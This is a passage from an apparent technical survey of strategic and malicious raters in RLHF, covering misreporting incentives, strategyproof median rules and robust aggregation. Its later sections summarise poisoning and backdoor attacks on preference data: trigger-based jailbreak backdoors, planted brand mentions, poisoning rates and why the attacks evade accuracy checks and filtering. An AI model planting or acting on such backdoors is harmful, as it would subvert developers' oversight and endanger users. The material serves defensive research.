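|---|---|---|
| Features (detail, warmth) | (1/2, 1/2) | (3/4, 0) |
| Rater 1's true reward | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Rater 2's true reward | 1/2 | 0 |
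| True total | 1 | 3/4 |
| Rater 1's reward if they report (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total the developer then sees | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Kleine Buening and colleagues use this example against Pessimistic Social Welfare, a 2024 method that estimates the raters' rewards and seeks the policy with the highest welfare, allowing for estimation error. With plenty of honest data, the method selects a. If rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth, the false weight on warmth cancels rater 2's real weight, and the method selects b. Rater 1's utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the raters' true total utility falls from 1 to 3/4.

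A smaller lie would also work, since any reported warmth weight below −1/2 has the same effect. So does exaggerating the detail weight to more than 2. The lie would also be hard to spot in the labels. When comparing a with b, rater 1 picks b 56% of the time when honest and 68% with the false weights.

MaxMin-RLHF, which looks for the policy that is best for the worst-off rater, has the same weakness. Suppose rater 1 and the two outputs stay the same, but rater 2 has weights of (1/2, 1/2). Both raters now get 1/2 from a, while b gives rater 2 only 3/8, so honest reports select a. If rater 1 reports (1, −1), a appears to give rater 1 nothing, and the method switches to b. In this case the lie raises the total from 1 to 9/8, but it lowers what the worst-off rater gets from 1/2 to 3/8.

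Pooling everyone's labels into one reward model does not solve the problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with highlighting that the Borda count implicit in standard reward model fitting can give annotators a reason to misreport. Suppose three raters compare four answers in every possible pair and always pick the one they prefer. One ranks the answers A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them C, B, D, A. With honest labels, C wins seven comparisons, B six, A three and D two, so C gets the highest reward. The outvoted rater cannot get A chosen, but can label as though their ranking were B, A, D, C. Then B wins seven comparisons and C six, so the rater gets their second choice instead of their third.

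A single strategic rater can also do far more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this with an example where the rater exploits a feature that nobody cares about. The example has eleven raters and three features, X, Y and Z. Ten raters have a weight of 0.1 on X and care about nothing else. The eleventh has a weight of 1 on Y. Output a has only 0.9999 of X, while output b has 0.01 of Y and 0.99995 of Z. If everyone reports honestly, output a has a total reward of 0.9999 and output b has 0.01.

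The eleventh rater reports a weight of 1 on Z and zero on everything else. The reported total for b becomes 0.99995, just above the total for a, so Pessimistic Social Welfare selects b. The misreporting rater gains 0.01, while the other ten lose all their welfare. Shrinking the 0.01 brings the share of welfare lost as close to 100% as one likes. These figures are totals, as in the original proof. Averages would be eleven times smaller, but the share lost would be the same.

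The example depends on the ten honest raters having weak preferences. If each had a weight of 1 on X, the total for a would be almost 10, and one false report could not outweigh it. The developer could also defeat this lie by rescaling the weights so that every rater had equal influence, but that would discard information about who really cares more.

### Why strategyproofness has a cost

A theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s limits how much a better rule can achieve. It concerns voting rules that produce one winner from voters' rankings of the options. If voters may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, in which the winner is always the same voter's favourite among the options that can win. With only two possible winners, majority vote is strategyproof, because a false vote can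 only help the option the voter likes less.

Allowing randomness only slightly widens the set of strategyproof rules. Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof rule with a random element must be a lottery over rules that a single voter controls and rules that only ever choose between a fixed pair of options.

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply these results to RLHF by turning any strategyproof training method into a voting rule:

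1. Take a single prompt with one possible output for each option in the vote. Give each output a feature of its own, so that a rater can value it at any level without changing the value of the others.
2. Turn each voter's ranking into rewards. The top option gets 1, the next gets slightly less, say 0.99, and the rest get almost nothing, in the right order.
3. Run the training method on these rewards and declare the output it selects the winner.

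If no rater can gain by misreporting to the training method, no voter can gain by submitting a false ranking. The voting rule is therefore strategyproof, and the theorem applies to it.

Suppose there are seven raters and rater 1 is the dictator. Rater 1 ranks A first and B second, while the other six rank B first and A last. The method selects A, with a total reward of about 1, although B would give 6.99. If the method instead always chooses between a fixed pair of outputs, the result can be even worse, because all seven raters may prefer the same output outside the pair.

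Drawing the dictator at random does not help either. Suppose each of the seven raters has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and they all share the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The shared choice has a total value of 6.93, but any rater's favourite has a total of only about 1. Fixed pairs could include the shared choice, but if enough outputs could play this role, some will appear very rarely, and in the worst case the shared choice is one of those.

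As the second choice gets closer in value to the favourite, the ratio approaches 1/k. So no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, which is 14% with seven raters and 1% with a hundred. Collecting more labels doesn't raise this limit, because it applies even if the developer knows every reported reward exactly.

Kleine Buening and colleagues state this as a worst-case result. A dictatorship is harmless if everyone agrees on the best output, and some strategyproof methods may do well on ordinary data. In the bad cases, the rule cannot take into account how strongly people feel. Each of the seven raters would lose only 0.01 by accepting the shared second choice. But if the rule considered this, a rater could get their favourite by claiming that the second choice was worthless.

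### What the median can do

The theorem assumes that voters may hold any ranking, but in practice many rankings make no sense. The seven raters who scored a chatbot's caution had single-peaked preferences, so a rater who wanted a 6 could not prefer a 3 to a 5. The median is strategyproof for such preferences, a result associated with Hervé Moulin's 1980 work on voting.

The seven raters want 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 9, and the median is 5. If the rater who wants 6 reports 10, the lie that raised the mean to 5.71, the scores become 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 9 and 10, and the median is still 5. Any report of 5 or more leaves it there, and a report below 5 moves it further from the 6 this rater wants. The same is true for the other raters, because a misreport, if it moves the median at all, moves it away from the number the rater wants.

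In this example, using the strategyproof median instead of the mean does not reduce welfare if a rater's loss is the distance between the result and the number they want. The losses add up to 9 under the median and 9.43 under the mean. If the distances are squared, so that large disappointments count for more, the mean is slightly better, with a total of 22.9 against 23.

A language model's outputs have many features, and each rater gives each feature a weight. The natural extension is to take the median weight for each feature separately and choose the output with the highest reward under those medians. The geometric median, which treats all the features together, is not strategyproof in general. Whether taking separate medians works depends on which combinations of features the model can produce.

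In a variant of the two-rater example, three raters compare outputs a and b. Their weights on detail and warmth are (1, 0.4), (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). The median weights are 0.5 for detail and 0.4 for warmth, so a gets a reward of 0.45 and b gets 0.375. The first rater prefers b, which is worth 0.75 to them, to a, which is worth 0.7. By reporting a warmth weight of zero instead of 0.4, this rater lowers the median warmth weight to zero, and b wins.

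The lie worked because the model could add detail only by giving up warmth. Now suppose the model can combine any level of detail from 0 to 3/4 with any level of warmth from 0 to 1/2. Both median weights are positive, so the best output has the maximum of each. The rater gets 0.95 by being honest and couldn't get more by lying.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues base their method on this second situation. They assume that the average features a policy can achieve form a box, so the developer can raise or lower any feature without affecting the others. This is a strong assumption, because a chatbot's answers cannot usually be both very short and very detailed.

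Even with a box, the developer has to estimate the weights from noisy comparisons. The method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has five steps:

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each rater's labels to estimate that rater's weights.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a region that very probably contains the weights the rater used. Its width is proportional to √((d + log(k/p))/n), where p is the chance of error that the developer accepts.
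3. Pick one set of weights from every rater's region and take the median for each feature. Doing this for every possible choice gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by its average reward under whichever of those medians is least favourable to it.
5. Output the policy with the highest score.

The pessimism in step 4 is a common precaution when a developer has to learn from a fixed dataset. Without it, a policy could rank first only because few comparisons tested it and the estimates happened to be too high.

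If the developer knew every reported weight exactly, each rater would do best by reporting honestly. In a box, the best policy has the maximum of every feature with a positive median weight and the minimum of every feature with a negative one, so only the signs of the medians matter. Suppose a rater likes warmth. If the median weight on warmth is positive, the rater already has what they want. If it is negative, reporting a larger positive weight won't change it, because their report is already above the median.

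Estimation error creates a small incentive to lie. Suppose a rater's true weight on warmth is 0.1 and the estimate is typically off by 0.2. If the errors are normally distributed, the estimate will have the wrong sign about 31% of the time. The rater can make a wrong sign very unlikely by labelling as though the weight were 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this exaggeration doesn't weaken their welfare guarantee, because it keeps the sign correct.

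With probability at least 1 − p, the most a rater can gain by lying is

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/p))/n)

Halving this bound takes about four times as many comparisons per rater. The bound's constant includes a factor of 2 + exp(R) + exp(−R), where R is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 5 if R is 1 and about 22 if R is 3, so the bound may be loose in practice.

The number κ is large when the rater's comparisons give little information about some of the policies the method could select. For example, if the responses in each pair are about equally warm, the labels cannot show how the rater feels about warmth. Guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset usually require good data only about the best policy. Here the data must cover every policy, because a rater could lie to steer training towards any of them. Raters cannot change κ, because it depends on the pairs they see,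 not on their answers.

For welfare, the method's shortfall from the best policy is at most

constant × √(d log(k/p)/k) + constant × κ* × k√((d + log(k/p))/n)

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy, for the rater whose data cover it least. The term with k under the square root is the cost of using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows. The other term comes from estimation error and increases with the number of raters. Ignoring the logarithms, if the developer doubles the number of raters, each of them must label four times as many comparisons to keep the estimation term from growing. That is eight times as many labels in total, and it reduces the cost of the median by only about 30%. Even if all the raters have identical preferences, the factor of k remains in the estimation term.

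The proof also assumes that the median and mean weights converge to the same value as the number of raters grows. That is true if raters' weights are spread symmetrically, but not if they are skewed. Suppose 70% of raters slightly dislike a feature, with a weight of −0.1, and 30% like it a lot, with a weight of 1. The mean is 0.23 and the median is −0.1, however many raters there are. The median rule will minimise the feature at the expense of the minority who like it a lot, although maximising it would give higher welfare.

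### Strategyproof rules as menus

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, from August 2026, leaves estimation aside and examines which rules are strategyproof if raters report their weights directly. Such a rule must use the other raters' reports to determine a menu of possible model behaviours for each rater, then select the item that is best according to that rater's own report. Raters cannot add to their own menu, so a false report cannot get them a better result.

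The seven scores show the same principle. One rater wants the result to be 6, and the other scores are 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 9. Under the median, this rater can move the result anywhere from 4 to 5. That range is the rater's menu, and an honest 6 produces 5, the best result on it. Under the mean, the menu runs from 4.29 to 5.71, but an honest 6 produces 5.14. The rater has a reason to lie because an honest score doesn't produce the best result on the menu.

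This description covers every strategyproof rule but does not list them. The paper calls finding an explicit list a long-standing open problem, even for lotteries over a finite number of options. It does identify one useful family, voting by issues. Suppose the deployed model will face many questions with two possible answers. Each rater's weights imply a preferred answer to each question, and the rule settles each question by a vote in which extra support never makes an answer less likely. The vote counts which answer a rater prefers but not how strongly, so raters gain nothing by exaggerating.

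In the two-rater example, rater 1 votes for b and rater 2 votes for a. If a coin toss breaks the tie, the expected total is 7/8, compared with 1 for the best output. Reporting (1, −1) would not help rater 1, because rater 1's vote would still be for b.

Random dictatorship belongs to the same family. For each question, the rule picks a rater at random and gives that rater's preferred answer. The developer does not need to run an actual lottery, because a single model whose answers vary randomly can have the same expected effect, or come as close to it as the developer likes.

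These rules ignore the strength of preferences, which can lower the total value to raters. Suppose a yes is worth 10 to one rater and −1 to each of nine others. Always answering yes gives a total of 1, a coin toss averages 0.5, and random dictatorship averages 0.1. The paper proves that random dictatorship's gain over a coin toss can be an arbitrarily small share of the best possible gain.

The losses were smaller on real data. When the paper tested random dictatorship on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the method lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare, and it lost less where majorities were larger. Still, some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot dataset ended up worse off than if the model had answered at random.

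Pooled RLHF, which approaches a strategyproof rule when raters' picks have no randomness, then also belongs to this family, provided the training questions resemble those the model will face. This result concerns a model that chooses between two answers at random, with probabilities that reflect the votes. In the Borda example, where one rater still gained by lying, the developer instead used the rewards to find the single highest-scoring answer out of four. Training a language model to produce high-reward outputs is closer to the Borda case, so the result offers less protection than it might appear to.

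### Groups, duplicate accounts and hostile raters

Under a strategyproof rule, no rater can gain by misreporting alone, but several raters may still gain by misreporting together. Suppose a policy can set each of two features to +1 or −1, and the developer sets each feature to the sign of its median weight.

| Rater | True weights | Utility when everyone is honest | Utility when raters 1 and 2 cooperate |
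|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | (−1, 2) | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | (−2, −2) | 4 | −4 |
| Total | | 2 | −2 |

With honest reports, both medians are negative and the policy sets both features to −1. Raters 1 and 2 can agree to report positive weights on both features, so that each supports the feature the other cares about most. The policy then sets both features to +1, and both raters gain at rater 3's expense. The agreement is unstable because rater 1 could get 3 instead of 1 by reporting honestly. But raters who trust each other, or work for the same organisation, might keep to it.

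On a single scale with single-peaked preferences, the median does not have this problem. A group could raise the result above 5 only if someone who wants 5 or less reported a number above 5, and that person would end up worse off.

Even on a single scale, a rater can manipulate the median by opening duplicate accounts. If the rater who wants 6 opens four extra accounts and reports 6 from all of them, there are eleven scores and the median rises from 5 to 6, although none of the scores is false. The guarantee assumes that each account is a different person, and the welfare target of Kleine Buening and colleagues assumes that the raters represent the people the system should serve. To prevent this, the developer has to check who the raters are.

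Strategyproofness also does nothing to exclude unacceptable preferences. Someone who sincerely wants the model to give dangerous advice does best by labelling honestly, and their utility counts towards the welfare the developer is trying to maximise. The median does limit how far one such rater can move the result.

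## Attackers who try to corrupt the model

Strategyproof rules rely on raters wanting something that the developer is willing to give them. An attacker wants the model to fail, or to misbehave when triggered, so the developer cannot give the attacker a reason to report honestly. Defences against attackers therefore limit how much a given number of bad reports can change the trained model, whatever the motive behind them.

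### What the attacker controls, knows and wants

Some attackers, like the one Yang and colleagues defend against, can only flip labels in an existing dataset. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker with more access, a paid annotator who writes prompts and chooses between the model's two answers but cannot write the answers. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, studied an attacker who adds complete comparisons to a public dataset that developers download. Mandal and colleagues allow the most access, since their attacker can rewrite any part of an entry.

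Attackers also differ in what they know. A hired rater sees only their own tasks, while someone who has copied the dataset and knows the training method can calculate which labels affect the model most.

An attacker may want to damage the model in general or plant one behaviour in it. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular signal, called a trigger. An attacker can also plant a behaviour that appears without a trigger, such as praising a certain product.

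### Why defenders assume the worst

A defender who knew how an attacker would behave could often filter out the bad reports, but the attacker can study the filter and adapt. In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on distributed training, where many computers each propose a change to a model and a server combines the proposals. In one attack, the compromised computers sent honest proposals for 50 rounds, then began sending reversed ones. In another, their proposals stayed about one standard deviation from the honest average, so none looked like an outlier. Malicious raters could likewise build a good record before giving false scores, or keep their false scores plausible.

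Researchers often use the Byzantine model of attackers, which *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) describes for distributed training. These attackers may know the aggregation rule and everyone else's reports, work together, and submit anything they like. A guarantee proved under these conditions also covers every weaker attacker, so the defender needs only an upper limit on the number of bad reports.

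Milder assumptions tend to exclude the attackers a defender worries about. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) points out that some earlier models would require attackers to be less accurate than reliable raters on every item. But an attacker who wants to promote one product has no reason to rate the others inaccurately.

### Contamination and breakdown

The statistics behind these guarantees go back to a 1964 paper by Peter Huber. In Huber's contamination model, each observation comes from the honest distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution Q with probability ε, so the data follow

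(1 − ε)P + εQ

Q can be anything, and statisticians judge an estimate by its error under the worst possible Q. Suppose honest scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and all the scores from Q are far above the rest. The median then rises by about 0.28 points if ε is 10%, by 0.64 if it is 20% and by 1.9 if it is 40%. Collecting more data doesn't reduce these errors, because the share of bad scores stays the same.

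In Huber's model, the bad observations are selected at random. Mandal and colleagues use Huber's name for a version in which the attacker chooses them. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) also uses this stronger version, which statisticians call the strong corruption model. An attacker who can choose which observations to corrupt can do more damage. With the seven raters' scores of 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 9, replacing the 6 with a 0 lowers the mean from 5.14 to 4.29, but replacing the 9 with a 0 lowers it to 3.86.

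The breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted reports that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. If the scale had no limits, an attacker who replaced the rater who wants 6 could report −1,000 and drag the mean to about −139. A more extreme report would drag it further, so a single bad report is enough to break the mean, however many raters there are. The median would be 4 whether the attacker reported −1,000 or −1,000,000, because it depends only on the order of the scores. An attacker would need to control four of the seven reports to move it without limit. With a trimmed mean that drops the lowest and highest scores and averages the other five, the attacker would need two.

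No reasonable rule for combining reports is reliable when half of them may be corrupted. Suppose three raters report scores near 5 and three others report scores near 1,005. Either group could be the honest one, and no single answer is close to both. Corrupted reports can't affect a rule that always returns 5, but that rule isn't reasonable because it ignores the honest reports too.

### The seven raters under attack

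On the real scale of 0 to 10, an attacker who replaces the rater wanting 6 and reports 0 leaves the scores 0, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 9. The median falls from 5 to 4, slightly more than the mean, which falls by only 0.86 because the scale limits how far one score can move an average of seven. The median does better against larger groups. If three attackers replace the raters who want 5, 6 and 9 and all report 0, the mean falls to 2.29 and the median to 3. Three attackers cannot push the median outside the range of the honest scores, but four who agree on a number can set the median to it.

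The attacker moved the median even though the median is strategyproof. Strategyproofness means only that someone who sincerely wants an outcome of 0 does best by reporting 0, whether or not that outcome is good for anyone else.

Random dictatorship is strategyproof, but it doesn't limit the damage an attacker can do. One attacker among seven raters would determine the answer one time in seven, and that answer could be arbitrarily bad. The trimmed mean limits the damage one attacker can do, but raters can gain by lying. Honest reports give a trimmed mean of 4.8, and the rater who wants 6 can raise it to 5.4 by reporting 10.

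When reports cover many features, an attacker can spread false entries across them. Xie and colleagues studied two ways to extend the median to such reports. The geometric median treats each report as a point and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all of them. It can withstand attackers who control fewer than half of the raters. Taking a separate median for each feature also works when a different minority of raters is corrupt on each feature. This helps if someone has tampered with the stored dataset, because every report may contain a false entry even though most entries for each feature are honest. They also proved that any rule that picks one of the submitted reports fails in this situation.

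Attackers can do more damage when honest raters disagree. Bolatov and colleagues proved that their training method's error falls only to a floor proportional to how much the honest participants differ, so the floor would vanish if they all agreed. With the seven raters, three attackers could pull the median down to 3 because an honest rater already wanted 3. If every honest rater had wanted 5, the same three attackers could not have moved it. Preference data contain a lot of honest disagreement, so robust rules probably protect them less well than they protect repeated measurements of a single quantity.

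### Learning a cautious policy from corrupted comparisons

In a pairwise comparison, an attacker can submit only a wrong choice, not an extreme number, but wrong choices can still distort the fitted rewards. If 53 of 100 labels favour A, flipping five of them leaves 48, and the fitted reward favours B. The same attack would not reverse a 70–30 preference. An attacker who controls 1% of a dataset's labels can also concentrate the flips on a fifth of the pairs, which reverses 5% of the labels there.

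Mandal and colleagues developed the first provably robust method for this problem. In its general form, it has three steps:

1. Fit the rewards while leaving out the share ε of comparisons that they explain worst. The method fits a Bradley–Terry model, drops the comparisons to which the model gives the lowest probability, refits it to the rest, and repeats until the fit barely improves. Because the attacker may also have changed the outputs, a filter first removes comparisons with unusual features.
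2. Collect all the reward functions that explain the data nearly as well as the fitted one. The margin allowed for "nearly" includes a term proportional to ε, which does not shrink as the dataset grows.
3. Choose a policy that does well under the least favourable reward function in this collection. The method measures performance relative to a reference policy, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

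Step 3 guards against false labels with the same kind of pessimism as the pessimistic median. If the corrupted data are consistent with both a strong liking and a mild dislike for some feature, Step 3 gives the policy little push toward that feature.

The loss compared with the best policy depends on ε and on how well the comparisons cover the possible behaviours. If the comparisons vary enough in every feature, the bound on the loss grows almost in proportion to ε, and the fitted rewards are accurate enough to use directly, without the collection in step 2. Under weaker conditions, which mainly require good data about the policy the developer is aiming for, the bound grows with √ε or with the fourth root of ε. Reducing ε from 4% to 1% divides the bound by about 4 in the best case, by 2 under √ε, and by about 1.4 under the fourth root.

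Better algorithms are unlikely to remove this loss. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) obtains a √ε bound for several agents and cites earlier proofs that, in closely related problems, the loss must grow at least in proportion to ε. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* notes that lower bounds for learning from observed rewards also apply to comparisons or can be adapted to them.

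The bounds show how the loss grows but are little help in estimating its size. The √ε bound contains a factor of d^(3/2), where d is the number of features. With 100 features, that factor is 1,000, so at ε = 1% the formula gives 100 before any other constants, although the assumptions cap the reward at 10 per step. Mandal and colleagues tested their method in preliminary simulations of a grid world and left language models to future work.

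### Removing the most influential comparisons

Developers who use DPO have no separate reward model to fit robustly. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed a defence for a simplified form of DPO in which the logarithms of the model's output probabilities depend linearly on a set of features, apart from a normalising term. In this setting, reversing a label changes the training gradient by the same amount whatever the model has learned so far. If the model gives a label a probability of 0.8, the label pulls towards its own answer with strength 0.2, and the reversed label would pull the other way with strength 0.8, a total change of 1. At a probability of 0.5, each pull has strength 0.5, so the total change is also 1.

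The size of the change varies between comparisons because some pairs of outputs differ more than others. Before training starts, the developer can therefore calculate how much harm each possible flip would do. The method removes the K comparisons with the largest potential harm, where K is the most flips the developer thinks possible. A softer version keeps them at a reduced weight. Neither version tries to identify false labels.

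The guarantee is limited because trimming itself changes the gradient. Trimming is certain to help only if the removed comparisons favour much the same answers as the rest. Suppose 1,000 comparisons include 100 with a potential impact of 2 and 900 with an impact of 0.5, and the attacker can flip 100 labels. In ordinary DPO, the flips could shift the average gradient by up to 0.2. If trimming removes the 100 high-impact comparisons, flips among the remaining 900 could shift it by only 0.056. But the general formula allows the removal to change the gradient by as much as 0.25, which is more than the attacker could change it in ordinary DPO.

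In tests, trimming helped most against the kind of attack it was designed for. Yang and colleagues took 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset based on votes for answers on Reddit, and flipped 30% of the labels as a stress test. They then measured how far the resulting model diverged from one trained on clean data. When the attacker flipped the highest-impact comparisons, trimming reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attacker steered the model towards a chosen policy, the divergence was 0.130 with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and 0.118 with both the penalty and trimming. The developer knew the exact number of flips in these tests. If K is set below that number, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is set above, the method discards honest data for no benefit.

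Steering a whole policy takes many flips. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proved that the minimum number grows in proportion to how strongly the clean data pull the model away from the attacker's target. Doubling the amount of clean data of the same kind therefore about doubles the flips needed. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that the number of comparisons an attacker must add grows in line with the size of the dataset. Both results support measuring this kind of attacker by a share of the data, ε, instead of by a fixed number of labels.

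### When most raters are unreliable

The robust methods so far require more honest data than bad data. Steinhardt and colleagues remove this requirement by having a trusted person, whom they call the manager, also rate a small number of items.

In the basic version, there are as many items as raters, and each item has a quality between 0 and 1 in the manager's eyes. A share α of the raters is reliable, meaning that their ratings match the manager's on average and their errors are independent. The other raters can do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave. The aim is to find the best share β of the items, and t is how far the average quality of the chosen items may fall below that of the truly best ones. The method succeeds with a probability of at least 99% if

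ratings per rater ≥ constant / (β α³ t⁴)

ratings by the manager ≥ constant × log(1/(αβt)) / (β t²)

Neither figure depends on the number of raters or items, so the manager's share of the work becomes negligible in a very large project. Reliable raters can also be a minority. But the method requires many ratings. If 40% of raters are reliable, the manager wants the better half of the items, and t is 0.2, the formulas give about 19,500 ratings per rater and 160 by the manager, leaving out the unknown constants. Halving t multiplies the raters' work by 16. Steinhardt and colleagues regard the manager's figure as close to the minimum but think the raters' figure could probably be lower.

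The procedure has five steps:

1. Assign items to raters at random, with a cap on the number of ratings per rater and per item. Put the ratings in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item, and zeros where there is no rating.
2. Find a second table that selects a share β of the items in each row. The selections should agree with the ratings as far as possible, but they must also follow a small number of patterns across raters. This fills the gaps, because reliable raters have nearly the same list of best items even if no two of them rated the same ones.
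3. Have the manager rate a few random items after all the raters have finished, so that attackers cannot adapt to the manager's ratings.
4. Score each row by how well it agrees with the manager, keep the best share α of the rows, and average them.
5. Turn the average into a definite list by a random procedure that favours items with high averages. Check the list against more of the manager's ratings, and repeat the draw if its quality has dropped too far.

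The manager needs so few ratings because only a few large groups can exist. If 40% of raters are reliable, there can be at most two separate groups of that size, and a short test is enough to choose between them. The limit on selections per row stops raters from gaining influence by giving too many items the top score. Without the limit, if only 10% of the items are good, a rater who gave half of all items the top score would have more influence than the honest raters.

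Without the manager's ratings, the problem has no solution when reliable raters are a minority. Suppose 40 of 100 raters are reliable and rate answers 1, 2 and 3 highly and answers 4, 5 and 6 poorly. Another 40 do the same with the two sets of answers exchanged, and they copy the reliable raters' typical errors too. If answers 4, 5 and 6 were really the good ones, the two groups would swap roles and the table of ratings would look the same. Any method that uses only the table will therefore fail in one of the two cases. When reliable raters are a majority, there are too few attackers to imitate them in equal numbers.

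The reliable raters don't have to use the manager's scale, as long as they rank items in roughly the same order. For example, the manager might judge each item good or bad, and each reliable rating might match that judgement only 60% of the time. The method still works, but the guaranteed limit on the shortfall is six times as large. Agreement on the ranking is harder to meet with preference data, because honest raters may fall into groups with different values. Each group then forms its own pattern in the table, and the manager's ratings determine which group counts as reliable.

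### Poisoning experiments on language models

Experiments on language models have mostly tested planted behaviours. Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor that makes a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Baumgärtner and colleagues added comparisons that favoured positive or negative mentions of a company or group, without a trigger. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models for triggered mentions of brands and political topics. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a similar test in which prompts about AI make the model express a negative view of AI.

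| Experiment | What the attacker controlled | Share poisoned | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model | Prompts and labels | 0.5% | With the trigger, accuracy at recognising the safer answer fell from 73% to 43% |
| Rando and Tramèr, final model | Prompts and labels | About 5% | The trigger produced harmful answers on topics not seen in training |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Whole comparisons | 1% or 4.6% | The final model showed the planted behaviour in 18 of 24 cases |
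| Fu and colleagues | Prompts and preferred answers | 3% | Triggered mentions rose by less than 1 to more than 80 percentage points, depending on the model |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Preference pairs | 10% | The attack succeeded 30% of the time on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model |

Rando and Tramèr needed about ten times as much poisoned data to affect the final model as to corrupt the reward model. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes its own answers, and the reward model can reinforce only those answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimated that an attack on the reward data alone would probably fail unless the language model already produced the mentions the attacker wanted in more than about 5% of its answers. Above that rate, training amplifies the behaviour, and in most of their experiments a single round of training at least doubled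 its frequency.

This suggests that a practical defence is to get the reward model's data and the fine-tuning data from different sources. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among a poisoned model's answers, it rarely picked the planted ones until they made up the majority.

DPO has no such separation, and *SAFER* (2025) cites attacks on it that planted backdoors with 0.5% poisoned data. But in the 2026 results in the table, which also come from DPO, 10% poisoned data had only a limited effect. The models had learned to assign the poisoned answer a higher probability than the alternative, but often failed to produce it on new prompts. The share of poisoned data is therefore a poor predictor of an attack's success, and model size is not much better. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, triggered mentions rose by 8 points in the smallest Qwen-2.5 model, 78 in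 the 14-billion-parameter version and 54 in the 32-billion version. In Llama 2, the larger model was more resistant.

A backdoor attacker may not need much knowledge either. Rando and Tramèr got similar results from random poisoning and from an attack that used a clean reward model to select the most harmful conversations. Triggers have also become harder to list in advance. Fu and colleagues found that backdoors could respond to triggers that were absent from the poisoned data, and *GREAT* (2025) designs backdoors to do this, using a family of emotional expressions instead of a fixed phrase. A developer who searches for one suspicious string would miss such backdoors.

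The share of data that is poisoned may be the wrong measure of a backdoor attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) concludes that the number of samples an attacker needs hardly changes as datasets grow, so the safe share would shrink. This need not contradict the proofs about steering a whole policy, because ordinary comparisons counteract a policy that misbehaves everywhere but contain no trigger, so they hardly counteract a backdoor. The evidence from RLHF is less clear. Rando and Tramèr found that two passes of reinforcement learning at 3% poisoning had less effect than one pass at 5%, which suggests that the share still matters in RLHF.

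### Why average accuracy barely changes

In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, a reward model trained with 0.5% of its data poisoned scored 74.5% on ordinary test comparisons, slightly above the 73.1% of a model trained on clean data. With 10% poisoned, the score was still 74.1%, although accuracy on comparisons containing the trigger had fallen to 27%. Only the poisoned comparisons contain the trigger, so a flexible model can learn both patterns without compromising on either. Flipped labels scattered across ordinary comparisons, however, contradict the labels on similar comparisons, and the model has to compromise between them.

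Including a few triggers in the test set would hardly help. If one prompt in a thousand contained the trigger, the model with 0.5% poisoning would lose about 0.03 percentage points of average accuracy, while chance alone typically moves the score by about 0.9 points with the 2,200 test comparisons that Rando and Tramèr used.

Poisoning is also difficult to spot by inspecting the training data. Harmful prompts are a normal part of safety training, so their presence doesn't prove that the data was poisoned, and Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their poisoned answers were very similar to the originals. *SAFER* lists several recent defences that filter preference data with heuristics or groups of models. Its own method breaks a reward model's internal activity into interpretable features and uses them to decide which comparisons to clean.

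Robust fitting has the same weakness. Mandal and colleagues drop the comparisons that fit the learned rewards worst, but once a model has learned the trigger, the poisoned comparisons fit well. Their guarantee also concerns average reward over the situations the model is expected to face, and a backdoor that only the attacker uses barely lowers that average.

A planted behaviour without a trigger is easier to find if someone reads the outputs. In some of the tests by Baumgärtner and colleagues, the final model mentioned the chosen company or group in at least 95% of its answers, even when the question was unrelated. The reward models used to train it still scored about 72% on ordinary comparisons, the same as before the attack.

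## How paying and checking raters changes what they report

Payments and checks influence raters while they are deciding how carefully to read and what to report, whereas robust statistics limit the damage from bad labels after raters have submitted them. Payments and checks work best on payment-seeking raters, who will answer carefully if careful answers pay enough to justify the effort.

Dasgupta and Ghosh, in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), treat carelessness as a choice. In their model, a rater who makes no effort is right half the time. Effort raises accuracy to the rater's personal maximum, but it is burdensome. A flat fee per label gives a rater motivated by payment no reason to make that effort.

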